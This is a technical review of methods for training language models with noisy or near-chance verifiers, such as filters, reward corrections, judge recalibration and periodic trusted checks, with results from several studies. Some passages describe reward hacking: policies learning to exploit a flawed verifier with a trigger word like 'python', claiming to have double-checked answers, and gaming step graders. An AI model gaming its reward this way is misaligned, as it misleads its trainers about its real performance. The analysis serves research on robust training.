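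A filter that keeps prompts of medium difficulty has the same weakness if it measures difficulty with the unreliable scorer. The policy solves the hard prompt 5% of the time, but the verifier accepts 45.5% of its answers, so the prompt appears to be of medium difficulty and the filter keeps it. The developer could estimate the true solve rate by subtracting the false positive rate from the acceptance rate and dividing by J, but J is 0.10 here, so the division also multiplies the sampling error by ten. With 64 responses, the corrected solve rate would have a standard error of about 62 percentage points.

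Some researchers think developers should make more use of hard prompts instead of dropping them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards most groups from hard prompts and so concentrates training on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It instead gives hard prompts more rollouts to make a correct answer more likely to appear. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further and amplifies the advantage of rare correct responses to hard prompts, a change that adds fewer than 30 lines of code to DAPO. It trains on DAPO's set of 17,000 mathematics problems, whose whole-number answers a program can check easily.

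Whether this advice is right depends on how the false positive rate compares with the solve rate. If a verifier accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

With a 1% solve rate, a false positive rate of 1% makes about half of the accepted answers wrong, even if the verifier accepts every right one. With the near-chance verifier and a 5% solve rate, 94% of accepted answers are wrong. Amplifying rare successes makes sense only when the verifier's false positive rate is far below the solve rate, because otherwise the trainer mostly amplifies mistakes.

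### Ordering prompts from easy to hard

A developer can also use a *curriculum*, which gives hard prompts a weight of zero until the policy has learned from easier ones. This could make a weak reward more useful. If training on easy prompts raises the solve rate on a hard prompt from 5% to 30%, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 6% to 34% with the same near-chance verifier. Under the equation for random errors, the expected push towards right answers becomes about 4.4 times as strong.

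However, the verifier may become less accurate as the policy improves, because a stronger policy's mistakes can be harder to catch. A curriculum also puts the least reliable rewards last, so no later training on accurate rewards can repair the damage. Mixing easy prompts into the final batches would reduce this risk. Gupta and Joshi's list of ten families of remedies for verifier errors doesn't include ordering prompts by difficulty, so the case for curricula with near-chance rewards rests mainly on reasoning like this.

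### Weighting groups by expected noise

Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, derive a weight for each group from an assumed error rate. They suppose that each reward flips at random with probability f, so J = 1 − 2f. If the verifier accepts a share r̄ of a group's responses, the estimated share of right answers is

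$$t = \frac{\bar r - f}{1 - 2f}$$

They set t to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. They then choose the weight that minimizes the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the one a perfect verifier would give. Leaving out a small stabilizing constant, the result is the correlation between observed and true rewards:

$$w = (1-2f)\,\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\bar r(1-\bar r)}}$$

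For an evenly split group, the weight is simply J. For lopsided groups it is lower, as the table shows for groups of eight.

| Responses accepted | f = 0.10 | f = 0.15 | f = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In the last column, where J = 0.10, only evenly split groups keep any weight. The example prompt with a 5% solve rate produces such groups about 26% of the time, so the method comes close to dropping a near-chance prompt, provided the developer assumes the right error rate for it.

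Shen and colleagues use a single f for all prompts. At f = 0.15, a group with one accepted answer in eight gets no weight. If an accurate checker accepted that answer, the method ignores what may be the policy's only success on a hard problem. Estimating f separately for each subject or type of checker would avoid this.

The method adds almost no computation. Shen and colleagues trained three models on 8,500 of the harder MATH problems and averaged their accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. With the method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 56.0%, compared with 51.5% with GRPO and 53.5% with Dr. GRPO. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct reached 49.7%, compared with 46.3% with GRPO and 47.3% with Dr. GRPO. These scores average the three best checkpoints of each run, which inflates the results for every method, and the Dr. GRPO figure for the 7B model comes from another paper.

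With 20% of the rewards flipped at random, GRPO learned almost nothing in 100 steps, while the weighted version kept improving. The baseline's failure is surprising, since 20% flips leave J at 0.6 and models in other experiments learned at lower values. The formula also assumes exactly this kind of noise, so the test doesn't show how the method handles systematic errors.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) weights prompts without assuming an error rate. It lowers the influence of groups whose responses disagree in meaning and raises the influence of groups whose rewards seem informative. The paper acknowledges that this weighting reduces variance but introduces bias, because the policy no longer optimizes average reward over the original prompts. On hard prompts, the method could also favour the wrong groups, because it gives a low weight to scattered answers even if some are right but does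 not penalize the same plausible mistake repeated consistently.

### Weighting individual scores by uncertainty

A group may contain some scores that are more reliable than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) therefore gives each response its own weight within GRPO:

$$w_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

A response keeps 80% of its advantage if the noise variance is a quarter of the signal variance, and 10% if the noise variance is nine times the signal variance. The noise estimate comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses errors on known examples to put an interval around each new prediction. A wide interval means an uncertain score. In the paper's main illustration, an atypical response has a falsely high score but also a wide interval, so it hardly affects the update.

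Disagreement among several reward models can supply the noise estimate instead. With five models, the developer has to train all five and run each of them on every response. The estimate also misses part of the error. Suppose reward model m gives a response the score

$$r_m = g + b + e_m$$

where g is its true quality, b is an error that all the models share and eₘ is an error specific to model m. The variance between the models' scores depends only on the eₘ. If all five overrate a confident wrong answer by the same amount, they agree perfectly and the answer keeps its full weight. Reward models trained on the same preference data are especially likely to share errors of this kind.

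### Keeping only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses

A reward model may be less reliable when it gives middling scores than when it gives very high or very low ones. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used this observation to filter training responses in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*. Their method samples five responses to a prompt, ranks them by score and trains on a selection of them with PPO. They compared three ways of selecting responses with training on all five, using a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on three sets of programming problems.

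| Responses used for training | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| All five | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Highest-scoring only | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Highest-scoring and random others | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Highest- and lowest-scoring | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

Training only on the highest-scoring response removed most of the benefit, because training also has to push the policy away from bad responses. The other two filters did slightly better than using all five responses. On LeetCode, the hardest set and the one where the reward model was least accurate, the model trained with the better filter solved about five more of the 160 problems. The filters also save computation because they train on only two of every five responses, although all the methods generate and score the same number.

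Some of the filter's benefit probably comes from sampling several responses to each prompt and training on those that differ most in score, rather than from reducing noise. In experiments on school mathematics, Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward model with a check against the correct answer, which left few errors for the filter to remove. The filter still improved on ordinary PPO by 1.7 points on one benchmark and 0.4 on another. With the reward model, it improved on PPO by 2.1 and 2.8 points.

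One recommendation is to choose a filter by how well reward predicts true quality among the responses it keeps, measured by R², the share of variation in quality that a straight line explains. But this R² is calculated after grouping responses with similar rewards and averaging their quality, which hides errors on individual responses, so a scorer that is often wrong can still have a high R². The measure also requires knowing the true quality of a sample of responses, which is hard to get for the prompts where the scorer is near chance.

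### Soft weights and hard filters

Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping every response but making those with extreme scores more likely to enter training. Their strongest version scored 81.9% on HumanEval and 76.5% on MBPP, about the same as the rank-based filters. The choice between weighting and filtering mattered more in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, which modifies training on majority votes.

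The method takes 64 responses to a question. For each one, a language model writes a short Python program that repeats the calculation. If the program's output matches the response's answer, the response gets ω votes; otherwise it gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the label. With ω = 1 this is ordinary majority voting, and with a very large ω it becomes a hard filter that ignores unverified responses.

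Training with the weighted vote beat training with the plain one in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8% with ω = 5. Moderate weights above 1 generally helped, while hard filtering lowered accuracy. Some of the plain-vote results come from the original *TTRL* study, so differences in setup could have contributed to several of the 15 wins.

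For the three models where the researchers checked the verifier, only 25 to 39% of the responses it approved were right. The policies were right only about 14 to 21% of the time, as calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, so approval nearly doubled the chance that a response was right. The verifier approved 41 to 59% of right answers and about 20 to 23% of wrong ones, so J, the difference between these rates, was between 0.21 and 0.36. The result shows that a weak verifier can help, but it doesn't show that a verifier with J = 0.05 would.

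A hard filter can discard the right answer even when most responses agree on it. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses give the right answer, six give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. The verifier fails to translate the right method into code and approves none of the 40, but it approves two of the six. A hard filter then chooses the wrong answer by two votes to none. With ω = 5, each approved response counts as five votes, and the right answer wins by 40 votes to 14. Soft weights can fail when the popular answer is wrong. If 40 responses share a mistake and only two of six right responses pass, the mistake still wins.

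With 16 responses per question, the verifier-weighted vote reached 20.0% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for a plain vote among 64, and used about 60% fewer tokens. But a very weak verifier with 0.5 billion parameters made the labels less stable than plain voting did, so soft weighting reduces the damage from a bad verifier but doesn't eliminate it.

### Confident mistakes

A filter based on uncertainty keeps the scores that the scorer seems sure of, including its confident mistakes. Suppose an AI judge gives 100 verdicts on hard prompts. It guesses on 40 and gets 20 wrong, and it is sure of the other 60 but gets 10 wrong. Dropping the guesses lowers the error rate from 30% to 17%, but it also raises the share of confident mistakes from 10% to 17%. Wrong guesses partly cancel out, but confident mistakes recur, and with the guesses gone the policy learns from those mistakes with less noise.

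The errors such a filter misses may be more dangerous than the ones it catches. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that always rewarded "python" did far more damage than one that rewarded it half the time.

Comparing several judges catches more mistakes, but not all of them. In Kohli's test of nine judges, requiring unanimity would have removed at least 229 of the majority vote's 280 mistakes. It would also have removed every correct verdict on which at least one judge disagreed, and hard prompts probably produce many such verdicts.

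Filtering by score has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues describe a program for converting fractions to decimals that combined parts of two correct solutions but misplaced a bracket, so it would return "0(.3)" instead of "0.(3)" for 1/3. The reward model gave it a high score, and the researchers say even GPT-4 had trouble finding the mistake. A correct but less readable program got a low score. A filter that keeps the highest- and lowest-scoring responses could select both programs and teach the policy to prefer the incorrect one.

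Uncertainty weights can still remove some systematic errors. If a policy drifts towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, a good uncertainty estimate should flag them, as in the example of the atypical response with a wide interval. It is much less likely to flag a plausible mistake that resembles the correct answers in that data. This is a serious weakness on hard prompts, where the remaining mistakes tend to be plausible.

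A developer can check whether the remaining errors follow a pattern by having experts label a random sample of the scores that the filter keeps. If the errors look unrelated, the filter has probably worked, and longer training may overcome them. If many of them share a feature that the policy can reproduce, such as a claim to have double-checked the answer, adjusting the weights further won't help, and the developer has to correct the scorer or check its scores some other way.

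## Correcting or re-checking unreliable rewards

A developer who knows how often a verifier makes mistakes can use a formula to adjust the rewards so that random errors cancel on average. Cai and colleagues derived two such corrections in 2025 and built both into GRPO. El Mansouri and colleagues adapted a similar formula from research on supervised learning with wrong labels. The developer still has to check some answers against a more reliable source to learn which ones are right, because these formulas add no information about individual answers.

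### The backward correction

As before, let a be the share of right answers the verifier accepts and b the share of wrong ones, so J = a − b. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides by J:

$$\hat r = \frac{r - b}{J}$$

The correction changes the average reward for a right answer from a to (a − b)/J = 1, and for a wrong answer from b to 0. A perfect verifier would also give rewards of 1 and 0.

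Individual rewards can be far from these averages. With the near-chance verifier from earlier sections (a = 0.55, b = 0.45), every accepted answer gets 5.5 and every rejected one gets −4.5. The standard deviation of the reward grows from about 0.5 to about 5. Dividing by J = 0.10 multiplies both the noise and the small difference in average reward between right and wrong answers by ten, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. The policy therefore needs as many rollouts as before to learn which answers are right.

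The formula also needs accurate error rates. Suppose a developer estimates them from 747 right and 747 wrong answers, and the true J is 0.10. The 95% interval for J then runs from about 0.05 to 0.15, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 7 to 20. Cai and colleagues tested wrong estimates at a true J of 0.7. The backward correction still worked well when the estimates were too low, but accuracy fell when they were too high, because overestimates make the denominator too small.

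### Why group normalization cancels the correction

GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Subtracting b from every reward shifts the mean by the same amount, and dividing by J changes the standard deviation by the same factor, so

$$\frac{\hat r_i - \text{mean}(\hat r)}{\text{std}(\hat r)} = \frac{(r_i - \text{mean}(r))/J}{\text{std}(r)/J} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

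If the near-chance verifier accepts three answers in a group of eight, the accepted answers get an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77 without the correction. The correction changes the rewards to 5.5 for the accepted answers and −4.5 for the others, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 4.84, but the advantages are still +1.29 and −0.77.

Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. They subtract from each corrected reward the average of the other corrected rewards in the group, which gives

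$$A_i = \frac{G}{(G-1)\,J}\,\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r)\big)$$

This equals a constant times the advantage that Dr. GRPO would compute from the uncorrected rewards. If J is the same for every prompt, raising the learning rate has the same effect, which is why Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

With a KL penalty, the correction can also change where training ends. Without division by the standard deviation, the earlier formula for the final solve rate s* becomes

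$$\log\frac{s^*}{1-s^*} = \log\frac{s_0}{1-s_0} + \frac{J}{\beta}$$

With a starting solve rate s₀ of 5%, J = 0.10 and a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the solve rate settles at 12.5%. The correction replaces J with 1, and the solve rate then settles at about 99.9%. But a developer could get the same result from uncorrected rewards by reducing β to 0.01.

If the developer uses separate error rates for different prompts, the correction no longer just rescales training. It also changes how much each prompt counts, which makes training worse. In the earlier batch, 80 prompts have J = 0.9 and 20 hard prompts have J = 0.05. Dividing each prompt's rewards by its own J gives each hard prompt 18 times the weight of an easy one. This lowers the batch's signal-to-noise ratio from 7.30 to 1.11, so training needs about 43 times as many updates to accumulate equally clear evidence. Weighting each prompt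 in proportion to J would instead maximize the ratio.

### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate, f = 1 − a. It skips the group comparison and multiplies the gradient of each response by a fixed weight:

$$w = \begin{cases} f & \text{if the verifier accepts the response} \\ f - 1 & \text{if it rejects the response} \end{cases}$$

With f = 0.45, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.45 and a rejected one −0.55. The weights average zero for right answers and −J, or −0.10 here, for wrong ones. The policy improves because training makes wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones.

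The weight is the reward minus the constant a. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change the average update, because a policy cannot make all its responses more likely at once. Under random errors, the forward correction therefore moves the policy in the same average direction as uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this for the idealized case but argue that the constant still matters in practice, where trainers use small batches, clipping and a KL penalty. This equivalence would also explain why accuracy hardly changed when they set the false negative rate up to ten points too high or too low.

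In practice, the forward correction differs from standard GRPO mainly in groups where all the rewards are the same. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, standard GRPO makes no update, whereas the forward correction makes all eight less likely. This may help a policy move away from an approach that keeps failing, but it can also add a lot of noise on hard prompts. Suppose the solve rate is 5% and the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and no wrong ones. The squared weight then averages 0.62, compared with 0.04 if the trainer subtracts the average reward instead.

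To estimate f during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that acts as a second verifier. For example, a rule-based checker might accept 300 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV might then accept seven of 70 sampled from the 700 rejected. Applying that 10% rate to all 700 gives an estimated 70 false negatives among 370 right answers, so the estimate of f is about 19%.

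This estimate assumes that the checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV is always right. On hard prompts, even a few mistakes by TinyV can distort it. For example, if 50 of 1,000 answers are right and the checker accepts 40 of them, the true false negative rate is 20%. If TinyV accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, the estimated rate is about 72%.

### Results of the corrections

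Cai and colleagues tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV could overturn the checker's rejections.

| Policy | Checker alone | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
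| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers.

Both corrections produced much larger gains in the experiment where the verifier's errors depended on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended at 17.6% without a correction. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one, about as high as with the ordinary checker.

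A formula with constant error rates contains no information about which answers the verifier misjudged, so it is hard to see how it could have recovered so much. Unlike the baseline, the corrected runs also did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Isolating the effect of the correction would require a run with uncorrected rewards, no division and a well-chosen learning rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues provide a cleaner test because their baseline, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation either. They applied a correction with the same formula as the backward correction to two models trained on grade-school mathematics with random errors in the rewards. The table shows how much the correction raised accuracy and how far that accuracy was from the accuracy reached with correct rewards.

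| J | Qwen3-0.6B, gain from correction | Qwen3-0.6B, compared with clean run | Llama-3.2-1B, gain from correction | Llama-3.2-1B, compared with clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.7 | −2.6 | +10.4 | +4.9 |
| 0.7 | +1.8 | −3.2 | +11.2 | +5.4 |
| 0.5 | +4.7 | −3.8 | +15.5 | +2.8 |
| 0.3 | +6.1 | −6.0 | +4.5 | −11.0 |
| 0.1 | +8.0 | −18.0 | +3.6 | −27.2 |

The correction helped at every noise level, but at J = 0.1 it recovered only 31% of Qwen's loss and 12% of Llama's. This fits the argument that rescaling makes training faster without making the rewards more informative.

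Llama's results at higher J are puzzling. At J = 0.8 the correction multiplies each advantage by only 1.25, yet accuracy rose by 10.4 points and ended above the clean run's. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also regularizes training, which helps the model do better on new problems. Chance differences between runs could also explain some of the gain.

For standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues designed a version that does not cancel. It divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. They get this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting what the verifier's errors should have added. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B with two real reward models, whose scores they converted to accept or reject.

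| Reward model | No correction | Corrected rewards, ordinary standard deviation | Corrected rewards, estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data | 76.5% | 72.8% | 79.1% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4% | 73.1% | 75.2% |

El Mansouri and colleagues interpret the drop to 72.8% as evidence that the method needs both parts. But by their own argument, corrected rewards with the ordinary standard deviation give the same updates as no correction. The differences between the first two columns, −3.7 and +0.8 points, are therefore probably due to chance. The full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than the 3.7-point difference.

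The estimated standard deviation would be unusable when the verifier is near chance and groups are small. Our near-chance verifier's errors add 24.75 to the variance of the corrected rewards, while the true variance on a prompt with a 5% solve rate is only 0.05. In a group of eight with four accepted answers, the estimate of the true variance is 3.8. With two or six accepted answers, it is −3.3. About 30% of the groups for this prompt would have a negative estimate, which the algorithm replaces with a small positive constant. Dividing by the square root of that constant can produce very large advantages.

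With Dr. GRPO, the correction improved grade-school mathematics results by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two policies and the same two reward models. The most relevant test for near-chance rewards used a reward model for code that accepted 53% of incorrect programs and rejected 23% of correct ones, so J was 0.24. The correction raised one policy's accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

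These tests also required many labels. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the mathematics training problems, about 1,500, to estimate the error rates. They created wrong answers by changing numbers in correct solutions. If such changes are easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes, the estimated false positive rate will be too low.

### Labels based on the model's own mistakes

The corrections fail when wrong labels reward mistakes that the policy already makes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a dataset in which half the labels were the model's own wrong answers. They gave the forward correction the true noise rates, so poor estimates could not explain its failure. They also tried four other modifications of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO and DAPO. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than two points on every benchmark, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with clean labels.

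Results were similar with human errors. Models trained on the original BIRD database questions with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected questions. One of the five models did clearly worse with the forward correction than with ordinary GRPO.

The reason is that J is 1 on questions with right labels but negative on questions with wrong ones. If half the labels are wrong and a third of the wrong answers match the false label, the average J is about 0.33. The backward correction then triples every reward, including those that teach the policy the false labels. To reverse those rewards, the developer would have to know which labels are wrong, and could then fix the labels instead. Zhu and Kang tested only the forward correction, but the same reasoning applies to any correction that uses one pair of error rates for all questions.

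Cai and colleagues give a formula for the bias that remains after the correction when the verifier's errors depend on more than whether a response is correct. This bias is the covariance, among equally correct responses, between a response's weight and the gradient that makes the response more likely. For example, if the verifier tends to accept wrong answers that claim to have been double-checked, corrected training still pushes the model towards making that claim. They recommend combining the correction with a better verifier in such cases.

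### Recalibrating a judge

A judge that returns a probability can rank answers well and still be too confident. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, studied this problem with a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a problem and a response, without an answer key, and gives a probability p that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the options in both orders, average the results and adjust the average with two constants:

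$$r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-k \log\frac{p}{1-p} - m\big)}$$

The constant m shifts all the probabilities up or down, and k spreads them out or pulls them together. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted m and k to 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept both values fixed during training.

On a general set of competition problems, the judge worked about as well as the answer key. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge, 76.9% with the answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. When the same starting model was trained on 1,758 hard problems, each of which it had solved in at most three of eight attempts, accuracy reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. Only one policy was trained with each reward, so this difference could be due to chance.

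On the hard problems, the judge had an *AUROC* of 0.89, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. That would correspond to J = 0.78, far from chance. But AUROC also compares answers to different problems, so a judge can do well partly by recognizing which problems are easier. GRPO needs the judge to rank answers to the same problem correctly, which is harder. In the run on the general set, the judge had an AUROC of 0.956, but when only one of eight answers was right, it ranked that answer first 59% of the time.

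The judge's probabilities on the hard problems averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting the two constants on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. At 17% accuracy, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to detect an 11-point overstatement. At a 1% solve rate, though, 100 answers would include only about one correct answer.

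The evidence for refitting comes from fixed sets of answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the average gap between the judge's stated probability and its accuracy. Refitting on 100 answers from the same subject reduced this gap from 0.088 to 0.075 on the GPQA science questions and from 0.142 to 0.090 on code. It's unclear how much this would help training on hard problems, because refitting keeps the order of the scores. If the judge scores a plausible mistake above the right answer, it will still do so after refitting.

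Calibration can still protect a policy when the scorer provides little information. With the near-chance verifier and a 5% solve rate, about 6.0% of accepted answers and 4.1% of rejected ones are right. Calibrated rewards would be 0.060 and 0.041, compared with 5.5 and −4.5 under the backward correction. The small gap between the calibrated rewards produces small updates, which reduces the weight of near-chance prompts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo this, but Agnihotri and Kapoor used Dr. GRPO, which omits that step.

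### Graded credit when every rollout fails

Agnihotri and Kapoor's *hybrid reward* lets a policy learn from a group even when all its answers are wrong. It gives wrong answers partial credit according to how far each solution gets before its first mistake. The judge assigns a probability q to each possible location of the first error in a solution with n steps. The progress score is

$$\text{progress} = q(\text{no error}) + \sum_{k=1}^{n} q(\text{step } k)\,\frac{k-1}{n}$$

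An answer that matches the key gets 1, and any other answer gets half its progress score. Suppose the judge is certain that a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7. Its progress score is 0.6, so its reward is 0.3. If it first went wrong at step 2, it would get 0.05. An answer that doesn't match the key can earn at most 0.5, so the judge cannot make it outscore one that does.

To check whether the judge was finding real errors, Agnihotri and Kapoor had the policy restart 800 failed solutions from just before and just after the step the judge had marked. The policy reached the right answer in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With randomly chosen steps, the figures were 9.1% and 9.7%. The judge's marks are therefore informative, although they are not always right.

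During training on the 1,758 hard problems, 42 to 51% of the groups contained only wrong answers, and with the hybrid reward all of these could produce an update. The policy scored 75.7% on MATH-500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key alone, and 52.1% on the benchmark's hardest level, compared with 50.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The hybrid reward needs a reliable answer key, so it addresses missing rewards more than unreliable ones.

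Without the answer key, Agnihotri and Kapoor combined the progress score with the judge's probability that the answer was right. In that run, the average reward was 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones. They attribute the small gap to the judge's overconfidence, but roughly half of the 0.41 was probably credit for progress. Tiwari and colleagues showed that policies have exploited other models that grade individual steps, so seeing no exploitation in 50 training steps is only limited reassurance.

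### Using a few trusted labels

A developer who can check only some of the rewards has to decide when to check them. Egashira and colleagues tried replacing their flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. When they used the perfect verifier every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly just delayed. In the case that led to collapse, this only slowed the decline, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent the collapse.

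On a plateau, the flawed verifier accepts almost every answer, so the steps that use it barely change the policy. The steps with correct rewards can then improve the policy without much interference. When a policy is collapsing, the flawed verifier keeps rewarding a harmful habit between checks. The habit still earns a reward 90% of the time with a check on every tenth step, and about half the time with a check on every second step. This matches the earlier finding that the word "python" did little damage when the verifier rewarded it at random half the time.

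Even frequent checks usually did not remove the habit. The flawed verifier's false positive rate still rose to 100%, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. If the developer later stops the checks, the flawed verifier will again fail to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

The checks may also be expensive. Each step in these experiments used 64 new questions, so a 500-step run needs correct answers to 3,200 questions if every tenth step is checked, or 16,000 if every second step is. A program can supply the answers for arithmetic, but hard scientific questions might require an expert.

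Choosing which answers to check can make each label more useful. Of 1,000 answers to the prompt with a 5% solve rate, the near-chance verifier accepts 455. The table compares checking those 455 with checking 455 chosen at random from the full 1,000, assuming the checks are perfect.

| Answers checked | Rewarded answers that are right | J after checking | Advantage gap, J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
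| 455 at random | 14% | 0.51 | 1.15 |
| The 455 that the verifier accepted | 100% | 0.55 | 3.36 |

Both methods raise J by about the same amount, but targeted checks make the advantage gap nearly three times as large because they remove every false positive. If 455 checks are too many, the developer can check a random sample of the accepted answers and give the rest no reward. The policy will then learn more slowly, but it can't get a reward for a wrong answer just because the near-chance verifier accepted it.

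Cai and colleagues instead use appeals to check rejected answers. This suits a rule-based checker, which rejects many right answers but accepts few wrong ones. On the near-chance prompt, only about 4% of the rejected answers are right, so a developer would check about 24 of them for each false negative found.

### Remedies by type of error

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error. The table separates errors tied to particular questions or answer formats from errors that a policy can exploit on many prompts with the same habit. "Untested" means that none of the experiments described above tried that remedy against that kind of error.

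| Remedy | Random errors | Errors tied to a question or format | Errors exploitable across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and weights | Helped with 20% of rewards flipped | Weighted votes helped with natural errors | Untested |
| Backward correction | Helped at J = 0.7 (Cai and colleagues) | Helped with format errors; untested on wrong labels | Untested |
| Forward correction | Helped at J = 0.7 (Cai and colleagues) | Helped with format errors; failed on wrong labels (Zhu and Kang) | Untested |
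| Noise-corrected GRPO and Dr. GRPO | Recovered 12 to 31% of the loss at J = 0.1 (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Small to moderate gains with real reward models; untested on wrong labels | Untested |
| Recalibration on hard answers | Untested | Improved probabilities on fixed answers; untested in training | Untested |
| Hybrid reward with a reliable answer key | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Perfect verifier every 10 steps | Untested | Untested | Turned plateaus into delays; did not prevent collapse (Egashira and colleagues) |
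| Perfect verifier every 2 steps | Untested | Untested | Prevented collapse, but the habit mostly remained (Egashira and colleagues) |
| Checking only accepted answers | Should help, by calculation; untested | Untested | Untested |
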